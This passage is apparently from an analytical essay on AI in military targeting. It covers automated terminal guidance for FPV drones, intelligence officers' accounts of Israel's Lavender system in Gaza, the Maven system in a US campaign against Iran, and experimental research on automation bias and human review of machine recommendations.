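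The last worry is the most serious, because it concerns who dies and whether the infantry gets the help it needs. The government partly addressed it by extending points to reconnaissance and supply missions. It is unclear whether the scheme has distorted the choice of targets, but researchers could study this by comparing strikes before and after a change in the points. The scheme's effect on pilots is just as unclear. One man in the Veteran Hub study described his work as a kind of "gamification", by which he meant setting himself harder targets and trying different weapons. Pilots can evidently turn killing into a contest without an official score, although a score may encourage it.

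### Automated guidance in the last stretch

The end of an FPV flight is often the hardest part. As the drone descends, hills or buildings may block its radio signal, and jammers near the target can cut the link. The pilot then loses both the video feed and control, and the drone will probably miss.

Automated guidance is meant to solve this problem. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen. Onboard software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. The pilot no longer has to fly the final approach, which demands a steady hand and a lot of practice. The crew still has to choose a position, launch the drone, fly it to the area, and find and identify the target, and Russian forces can attack the crew during this work.

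In September 2026, Kryzhanivska wrote that people still conducted most drone operations and that this was changing only gradually. She attributes the success of the Hornet, an American-made strike drone with AI, partly to the experienced Azov Corps crews who fly it. She notes that experienced pilots can fly ordinary FPV missions at 15 to 25 kilometres, while a novice may struggle at a few kilometres. Software that handles only the last stretch of the flight would leave most of that gap.

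Automated guidance can force the pilot to decide earlier whether to strike. A pilot who steers by hand can turn away at the last moment if a supposed soldier proves to be a civilian or tries to surrender. With automated guidance, he can still do so while the link holds, provided the system lets him cancel the attack. Once the link fails, he can neither see the target nor call off the strike. A hand-flown drone would then probably miss, but a guided one continues towards whatever its software is tracking. The pilot must therefore be sure of the target when he marks it, while the drone is further away and the picture less detailed. Some FPV drones avoid the problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. As long as the cable holds, the pilot keeps the picture and control until impact.

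## What intelligence officers report about work with targeting algorithms

An intelligence officer who reviews targets proposed by software may know the person he approves for a strike only as a name, a score and a few seconds of someone's voice. The fullest public account of this work concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. For *‘Lavender’*, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI to generate targets.

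The officers spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military denies much of what they say. The officers disagree on some points but agree on the main steps of the work, and a lecture by an Israeli commander supports part of their description. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully judge such claims unless the army gives access to its systems.

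### From surveillance data to an air strike

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed a man in his home only if he was a senior commander. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence against him, find his address and phone number, and establish when he was home. The list of such targets held a few dozen names. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. The army then extended such attacks to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. It did not know who most of the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them.

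The army was also short of targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported strikes on 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

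Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software identified features these people shared and looked for them in everyone else. Abraham quotes examples of such features from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that supplies many of the army's targets. The examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book describes such machines in general, so Lavender may have used other features.

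The software gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People above a certain score became potential targets, and the army could change that threshold. An officer called B. said his unit attacked at a lower threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets. Lowering the threshold added people whose scores had not changed, including police officers and civil defence workers. The figure of 37,000 people given by four of the six officers was a peak that depended on the threshold.

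An officer then checked the name. The officers said that for junior targets, this meant confirming only that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. B. did this by listening to the target's voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. Nobody required him to look at the underlying intelligence or find out why Lavender had given a high score.

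The name then went into a tracking program such as "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when the man entered his family's house. An officer then marked the house for bombing. Relatively junior officers could decide whom to track. One said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Other software estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. It took the number of people who had lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half the neighbourhood was thought to have left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. The house might actually have been empty or sheltering several families. Two officers said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target in the first weeks of the war. According to B., the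 limit later fell to five and then rose again.

Hours could pass between the alert and the bomb. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved to another house with his family by the time the air force struck at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building it bombed. Software did most of the finding, fixing and tracking in the kill chain, and there was little assessment after strikes. For junior targets, Abraham reports, the army dropped its usual check after a strike, so the officers often did not know whether the target was dead or who had died with him.

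The army used other systems alongside Lavender, including Habsora, or "the Gospel", which proposes buildings instead of people as targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the army used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### The arithmetic of review

The labour needed to check a list of 37,000 names depends heavily on the time spent on each one. At 20 seconds per name, the list takes about 206 hours. The table is based on 12-hour shifts without breaks and an illustrative team of 20 officers.

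| Time per name | Total review time | 12-hour shifts | Time for 20 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 17 | less than a day |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 257 | 13 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 1,542 | 77 days |

At 30 minutes a name, the team would have needed two and a half months to check a list that the army wanted to use within weeks. With 100 officers, it could have finished in about 15 days, but this would have taken many trained people away from other work.

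Judging by B.'s own figures, the number of names seems not to have been the only reason for haste. If "dozens" meant 60 names a day, these checks took him only 20 minutes a day, while a 12-hour shift with no other duties would have allowed 12 minutes for each name. He probably had other duties, but he also said officers checked more carefully at first and stopped doing so once they saw the system was usually right. Another officer defended the short checks, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that in war one had to accept the software's margin of error.

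About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists. A 10 per cent error rate across 37,000 people would mean that about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

Checking the target's sex would catch few of the wrongly marked people, because the mistakes the officers described mostly affected men: police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. B. said the most common error arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. If nine in ten of the wrongly marked people were men, about 3,330 men would pass the check.

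A longer review would catch more errors. If 30 minutes with the original intelligence were enough to find half of them, officers would remove about 1,850 people from the list. The reviews would take roughly 18,300 extra hours, or about ten hours, less than one shift, for each wrongly marked person removed. Nobody has published the success rate of a longer review, and it might be lower than half, because an officer who reads the same faulty phone records as the software may reach the same wrong conclusion.

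The true number of errors could also differ from 3,700. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. Changes to the threshold matter more, because people with lower scores are more likely to be civilians. Suppose 20,000 people were above the threshold at the time of the test, and a lower threshold later added 17,000, a quarter of them wrongly. The list would then contain 6,250 errors, but the army could still quote the 10 per cent error rate from its test.

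The rate also depends on what the testers counted as an error. An officer who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the testers counted such people as Hamas operatives, they recorded some results as correct that would be errors under a stricter definition.

### How many of those marked were struck

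None of these figures shows how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked. According to Ben Daniel, the army said by 10 November 2023 that it had struck 15,000 targets in 35 days. It therefore cannot have struck everyone on the list separately in that time, especially since the targets included buildings that had nothing to do with Lavender. One bomb may also have killed several people whom Lavender had marked.

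The officers' accounts conflict on the extent of the bombing of junior militants. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said that the tracking programs eventually covered everyone whom Lavender had marked, a few weeks later, after Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. The army approved general use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war. If E. is right, the bombing was ending just as the most automatic phase of the review began, and the number of people killed because of that review could be far smaller than 37,000. The number could be much larger if the other officer is right. Even the army may not know it, because checks after strikes were lacking.

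The 20-second figure comes from B. alone, although a follow-up article in +972 Magazine, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes it to "intelligence officers" in general. Other officers may have spent more or less time. There is more support for the wider claim that checks on junior targets were brief and limited to the person's sex.

### What the Israeli military says

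The Guardian published the army's early response in full as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The army calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. It also denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one.

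In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes its procedure. A trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after considering legal and humanitarian advice. Commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians separately for every strike, and nobody may rely on Lavender or Habsora alone. The army also says its software has saved lives, telling the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage".

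Much of the army's answer describes what the rules require, whereas the officers describe what people did. Both can be accurate, since an army may relax or ignore a demanding procedure under pressure. But the accounts contradict each other on two points. The officers said that the army had expressly approved the use of Lavender's lists without further examination, and that it set fixed numbers of permissible civilian deaths for whole classes of target, but the army says it does neither.

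The better evidence supports the officers' account of what the software does. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, introduced as "Colonel Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and Abraham obtained the slides and a recording. The colonel described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that they had used the system in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. His account is hard to reconcile with the army's statement that it does not use AI to identify terrorists. But he stressed that people made the final decisions, so his lecture does not confirm that officers barely checked the names.

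The army could settle most of the dispute with its own records. Logs of how long each officer had a file open, which documents he consulted and how many names he rejected would show whether the independent examinations took place.

### How the officers describe their part

B. said that he had "zero added value as a human" beyond his stamp of approval. But he also trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and he said that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier".

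B.'s remark could mean that Lavender restrained revenge, because a soldier in mourning might have chosen targets more recklessly. It could also mean that the software removed a hesitation that might have saved someone. By his account, the software did not calm the superiors who set the pace. They shouted at officers to bring more targets and used the same software to widen the list when it ran short.

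Other officers saw their own choices as a larger part of the work. The man who had added 1,200 people to a tracking program thought it made sense at the time, but later saw it as a serious decision for someone so junior to have been able to make. An officer who called low-ranking militants "garbage targets" still thought bombing them was more ethical than toppling evacuated tower blocks as a deterrent. The officer who had objected to the training data said it bothered him.

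Even B. found it psychologically unusual to take part in a strike on a battalion commander knowing that it would kill more than 100 civilians, and said that it crossed "some red line". He also described a dissonance between his colleagues' frustration that the army was not attacking enough and the daily reports of another thousand dead in Gaza, most of them civilians. He spoke partly because he thought that the deaths would help Hamas to recruit and make Israelis less safe. The officer whose target had moved house by the time of the strike said that the incident made him want to speak.

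Two years later, Abraham and the filmmaker Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers who worked at screens. Some thought they had taken part in serious crimes. Others agreed to speak only after months of thought, out of guilt, shame or even pride in their professional achievements.

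Ben Daniel writes in *Why ‘NAZA’ terrifies Israel's liberal elite* (2026) that the soldiers in the film talk about killing in software industry terms such as datasets, thresholds and optimisation. He argues elsewhere that scores let officers see themselves as mere technicians. B.'s description of the work as statistical, neat and "very dry" supports this argument. But technical language does not prove that a person feels nothing, since people also use the words of their trade for work that troubles them. The officers who spoke of guilt, or of a red line, evidently did not see themselves only as technicians.

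The officers who speak are unlikely to be typical. They have grounds for their fear of retaliation, since Israel's army chief called the film a "blood libel" and the military examined legal action over leaks. Officers who are content with what they did, or too ashamed to talk about it, have little reason to take that risk.

### Watching and approving

A Reaper crew may watch one man for weeks before a strike and keep watching afterwards. B., by contrast, approved dozens of men as targets in a day. The reviewer of a junior target heard a voice for a few seconds. Afterwards, the air force might tell the reviewer whether the building had blown up, but nothing more.

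Enemark's reasoning about distance implies that Lavender's reviewers should have suffered less than drone crews, because they saw far less of the victim than crews see through a drone's camera. B.'s remark that the machine made it easier fits this prediction. But Campo's interviews suggest that watching a target for a long time adds little distress. If so, sparing reviewers that experience may reduce their distress only slightly.

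Some intelligence officers observed their victims much more closely than B. did. One told Abraham and Szor that in hundreds of cases he had known in real time that a family was going about its life, with a man talking to his wife, a television on or a baby crying, and had then cleared the strike. Asked why, he said he understood that the objective was to destroy. His work combined the intimacy of drone surveillance with the pace of a targeting office, so it is hard to tell from a job title alone what a person hears or sees.

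Approving targets in bulk may trouble people differently from carrying out drone strikes. A drone pilot who doubts a strike usually has one person in mind. An officer who approves 60 names a day at an error rate of 10 per cent can expect about six of them to be wrong, but cannot know which. His responsibility is spread over many strangers, which could make it easy to ignore or leave him with a doubt he can never resolve.

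The division of work also makes it easier for each person to believe that somebody else decided. In the army's description, the intelligence officer who approves a target does not order the strike. The commander who orders it relies on the officer's identification, and even a careful commander might reasonably assume that somebody had read the file. In B.'s account, the identification came from software, and his approval led to permission to bomb, subject to the estimate of civilian deaths.

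Watching a target gives an operator the chance to notice something the file leaves out, such as a child at the door, but does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. ntv's *Israelischer Drohnenpilot enthüllt, wie wahllos in Gaza getötet wurde* (2026) reports that an Israeli drone pilot told a newspaper about possible war crimes he had seen over Gaza and said that soldiers there had lost their humanity. Hours of video also did not prevent the attack on the convoy in Uruzgan. The reviewer of a Lavender target had less information than either of these crews, and so less reason to hesitate.

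All of this evidence is testimony, and none of it includes measurements of mental health. Abraham and Szor chose not to dwell on their interviewees' feelings, to keep attention on the victims. The surveys of exhaustion among American intelligence staff are only indirect evidence, because those staff were not approving dozens of strikes a day. A useful study would compare officers who approve targets with analysts in the same unit who do not, and record how many strikes each person had approved and what they had seen or heard. The study that Congress has ordered covers people who assess targets, so it should include some Americans who do similar work.

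### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the main American counterpart to the Israeli systems. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and proposes targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which secures long-term funding. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

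Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign and more than 13,000 in 38 days. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes overall. Brad Cooper, the admiral in command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Brennan thinks analysts must still know when to question what the software recommends.

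The pace alone does not show that anyone rushed. To spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in a day, the military would need 500 hours of work, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. For the average day of the campaign, it would need about 14 people. A large headquarters could find that many reviewers, and planners may also have examined some of the targets before the war began. Judging how much attention each target received would require knowing how many people reviewed targets and how long they had.

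Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Feldstein studies these systems at a think tank and did not work with Maven in the war, so this is an informed outsider's judgement. Cooper and Brennan describe the speed from the perspective of the commanders who benefit from it.

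On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. O'Connor cites media reports in which US officials confirmed American involvement. The reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These explanations point to different failures. If the intelligence was outdated, reviewers needed a newer photograph, and more time with the old file might not have helped. If warnings were ignored, someone had noticed the danger and the organisation failed to act, as it had in Uruzgan.

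Maven has also drawn attention to people whom analysts would otherwise have overlooked. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria that targeted the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. While most of the surveillance aircraft were watching his compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and took off the right arm of a third. The survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. The software had found a vehicle, as its designers intended, but someone still had to establish during the raid who was in it.

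Shabibi also examined the years after Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017 and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Which strikes used Maven is classified, so a rise in civilian harm during the same period could have had other causes, such as looser rules or more strikes.

According to O'Connor, Cooper told Washington in July 2026 that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. The Israeli army had faced the same problem in the first days of its war, and B. said that his unit responded by lowering the threshold. These accounts contain no evidence that American officers did so. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. An army that lowers its threshold without such checks cannot find out how many more mistakes it is making. The Israeli officers said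 their army had abandoned these checks for junior targets.

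## What experiments show about people who supervise machines

In an experiment, researchers can plant errors in a machine's advice and count the ones people catch. Testimony and strike investigations cannot provide this count, because armed forces do not publish how many bad recommendations their reviewers reject. Other experiments test how long people can stay alert while a machine does most of the work, and whether people feel less responsible when they act at a distance or under orders.

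### Long watches for rare events

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more echoes the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the 1940s with a clock-like device whose pointer moved round a blank face in small, regular steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. People watched it alone for two hours and reported the double jumps. After the first half-hour, the share they detected fell by some 10 to 15 percentage points. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It occurs even when signals are easy to see, as the double jumps were, because sustained attention is tiring, boredom makes the mind wander, and people who expect few signals become less inclined to report one.

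Supervising highly automated drones can be a similar task. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studied drone control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had people supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours while software did the scheduling, sometimes imperfectly. Her experiment, reported in *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, compared versions of the task that needed human input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants became less able to keep their attention on the screen as the session went on, and they were distracted for almost half the time. Yet they generally reacted faster as the session went on, perhaps because they were still learning the task.

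Distraction did not always hurt performance. The best performer concentrated for most of the session, but according to MIT News, the people with the next-highest scores did almost as well despite being distracted nearly a third of the time. Performance seems to depend on whether a person's attention returns when the task requires it. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Cummings, 2013) tested alerts meant to bring attention back. Each participant did one four-hour session with alerts and another without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but may not suit those who could concentrate without them.

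In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor in sonar images. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and completed four searches, each for five objects of a particular type. In three of the searches, software circled possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle. The software missed some targets and marked some harmless objects, much as the systems now in service do.

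The software's circles made no difference to detection, although the researchers had expected them to improve it. Rested participants found 79.4 per cent of the targets with the circles and 78.7 per cent without them. They accepted 27 per cent of the false circles and rejected 22 per cent of the correct ones, so they sometimes trusted the software too much and sometimes too little.

After a night without sleep, participants still found 78 per cent of the targets, and they finished in 73 minutes on average instead of 103. But they were more confident in their false alarms, so their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. This could lead to mistakes in real operations, because confidence ratings help determine which forces go to check or destroy a suspected threat.

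The steady detection rate does not prove that the software protected tired people from mistakes. Everyone had its help in the last two searches, so Smith and colleagues could not compare them with tired people who searched without it. Practice may also have made up for some of the fatigue. Targets were more common than in real missions, where operators may search an entire dataset and find none. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching too early.

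Tiredness reduced performance in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, an experiment in which people had to resolve conflicts the automation had missed. For each point by which a person's fatigue exceeded their own average, they were 1.4 times less likely to resolve such a conflict, and for each extra point of workload they were 1.75 times less likely. They were more likely to resolve one when they trusted the automation more. This doesn't fit easily with the view that trust makes people careless, but trust may have risen because a session was going well.

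### Taking advice about aircraft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of omission, as when an analyst ignores a vehicle because the software did not mark it, and errors of commission, as when an analyst approves a vehicle that the software marked wrongly. People can also reject good advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

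Concern about automation bias in targeting is more than twenty years old. Cummings worked on the design of a decision aid for US Navy controllers who redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight, and an early test found signs of automation bias. Automating more of the task did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. In a related simulation of missile planning, people used the automation more often under time pressure, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly.

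*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

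People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a question with two possible answers contradicts a person only about half of the time, and few people have reason to switch when an adviser agrees with them. The figure therefore implies that people gave way in nearly half of all disagreements.

How often people followed the AI depended on what they knew about the technology. The predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these rates count good and bad changes of mind together. Participants had also correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five aircraft in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had little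 to lose by taking advice.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice, compared with 23 per cent for the civilians. The gap was just as clear in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated probability of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per cent for a civilian.

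Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including classes on AI, may explain the difference. The cadets did respond to evidence of quality, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. But the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets were all at an American academy, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. They took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They also did much better in practice, getting 77 per cent correct compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. The model adjusted for practice scores and sex, but it could not adjust for the traits that lead people to choose a military academy.

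One result from the same experiment is doubtful. Both groups seemed to reject correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The calculation was supposed to include only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it used 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the number of *all* easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If it included rounds in which the AI and the participant agreed, many of those who "rejected" correct advice had probably given the right answer already and had no reason to change it.

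Within each group, cadets and young civilians, participants switched about as often on a human analyst's advice as on an algorithm's. In this task, automation bias may be mostly a general readiness to defer to an adviser.

### When a robot disagrees about killing

For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

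In the first experiment, with 135 students, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72 per cent initially to 54 per cent after a disagreement. In the second, with 423 adults online, participants reversed their identification in 67 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. A machine that displayed its answers in a text box changed people's minds nearly as often as a talking humanoid robot.

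Participants deferred to the robot most readily when they were unsure. Those who reversed their decisions had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept them. Participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves and were not told during the experiment who had been right, so deferring was not foolish. The experiment is better evidence of how much harm a bad adviser can do when people cannot see the results of their decisions than of human gullibility. Military reviewers are in a similar position when their army does not check who died in a strike.

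Participants were less willing to reverse their judgment when they had first identified the people in the image as civilians, but they still did so often, and some then fired.

### Experts given wrong advice

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether expertise helps, because researchers can give doctors cases with known answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

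| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so experience made a clear difference only when a suggestion was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong.

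Physicians who had taken a course on AI were also vulnerable to a chatbot's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 per cent of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment.

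### How approving everything can look accurate

A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide automation bias when the machine is usually right. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 950 are legitimate. One officer approves them all. Another reads each file and rejects 30 of the 50 wrong targets, but also rejects 40 legitimate ones by mistake. The first officer's overall accuracy is 95%, and the second's is 94%.

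| | Approves everything | Reads each file |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate targets approved | 950 | 910 |
| Legitimate targets rejected | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong targets approved | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong targets rejected | 0 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 94% |

The officer who does no checking scores better than the careful officer, who has prevented 30 wrongful strikes but looks slightly less accurate and much slower.

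The general rule is simple. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that a reviewer rejects and *f* the share of right ones that he rejects by mistake. Approving everything gives an accuracy of *p*, while checking gives

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Checking is therefore more accurate than approving everything only if *c*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong target as a right one. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. As the software improves, it becomes harder for a careful reviewer to match the accuracy of someone who approves everything.

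Accuracy treats a missed strike and the killing of an innocent person as equally bad, so it is the wrong measure. Commanders would learn more from the share of wrong targets that each reviewer stops and the share of legitimate ones he rejects. They could measure both by mixing known errors into the ordinary files. Airports similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine.

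Rare errors are also harder to catch. Reviewers wait for a wrong recommendation much as Mackworth's subjects waited for the clock's double jump, and the better the software, the longer they wait. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people missed errors more often when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The Israeli officer described the same pattern when he said that checks became less careful once his unit saw that Lavender was usually right. Most of the experiments on wrong advice used far more errors than a working system would produce. In these experiments, 30 per cent of the later suggestions to the radiologists were wrong, as were half of the recommendations to the physicians who received flawed advice. The experiments may therefore underestimate how many errors reviewers miss in routine work.

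False alarms can lead people to rely too little on a machine. Smith and colleagues cite a simulated drone task in which operators responded less to automated alerts when many were false. Mistakes on easy targets are especially damaging because people who see them may stop trusting the machine even on hard cases, where it might have helped.

### Remedies

Armed forces mention training more often than any other remedy, but neither the cadet study nor the trial in Pakistan randomly assigned people to receive it. The cadets made fewer errors than civilians, but perhaps for reasons other than training. The trial shows that 20 hours of instruction did not make physicians immune, but not whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The nine-country experiment also suggests that a short introduction to AI could backfire if it teaches people who knew nothing about AI just enough to make them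 overconfident.

Explanations of AI recommendations have not reliably protected people from the AI's errors, and a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *AI Consilium* also describes a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

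Researchers have also tried to make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI when people planned healthy meals. They propose requiring people to reflect before the AI gives its view, or having the AI give its view only on request. These ideas are reasonable, but other experiments suggest they would not be enough. Holbrook's own participants had to commit to an answer before they heard the robot's, and most changed their answers when it disagreed. The physicians in Pakistan could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and its errors still lowered their scores.

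A warning about particular recommendations has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, tested 72 physicians with AI training on six cases, three of which included a flawed recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show whether the traffic light or the accuracy information did more.

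The traffic light's ratings came from three other AI models, so its warning was in effect a second opinion from machines. The researchers had planted ChatGPT's errors themselves, and there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Real errors may be harder to catch this way. If several targeting systems use the same outdated map, they will all give the same wrong label to a building that has since become a school.

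None of these experiments tested a second human reviewer, although armed forces often rely on one. A useful trial would compare second reviewers who see the first reviewer's verdict with those who do not. Better interfaces may also help. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Airbus and Boeing cockpits to show that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's limits.

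Even with a successful remedy, a person and machine together might do no better than the machine alone. *AI Consilium* describes trials in which physicians with AI help did better than physicians without it, but did not necessarily outperform the AI alone. In medicine, this could be a reason to let the software work alone on some tasks. But a targeting officer has to judge more than whether the software identified someone correctly, because a strike on a correctly identified fighter can still be unlawful if it would kill too many bystanders.

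### Distance, orders and responsibility

For ethical reasons, few experiments have directly tested whether distance makes killing easier. In 2017, Abraham Rutchick and colleagues reported an experiment in which people operated a machine that they believed killed insects, though it harmed none. Participants who operated it remotely tried to kill more insects than those in the same room. The result supports the old idea that distance weakens inhibitions, but most people have few inhibitions about killing insects. Drone crews also describe watching one person for weeks through a powerful camera, which the experiment cannot reproduce.

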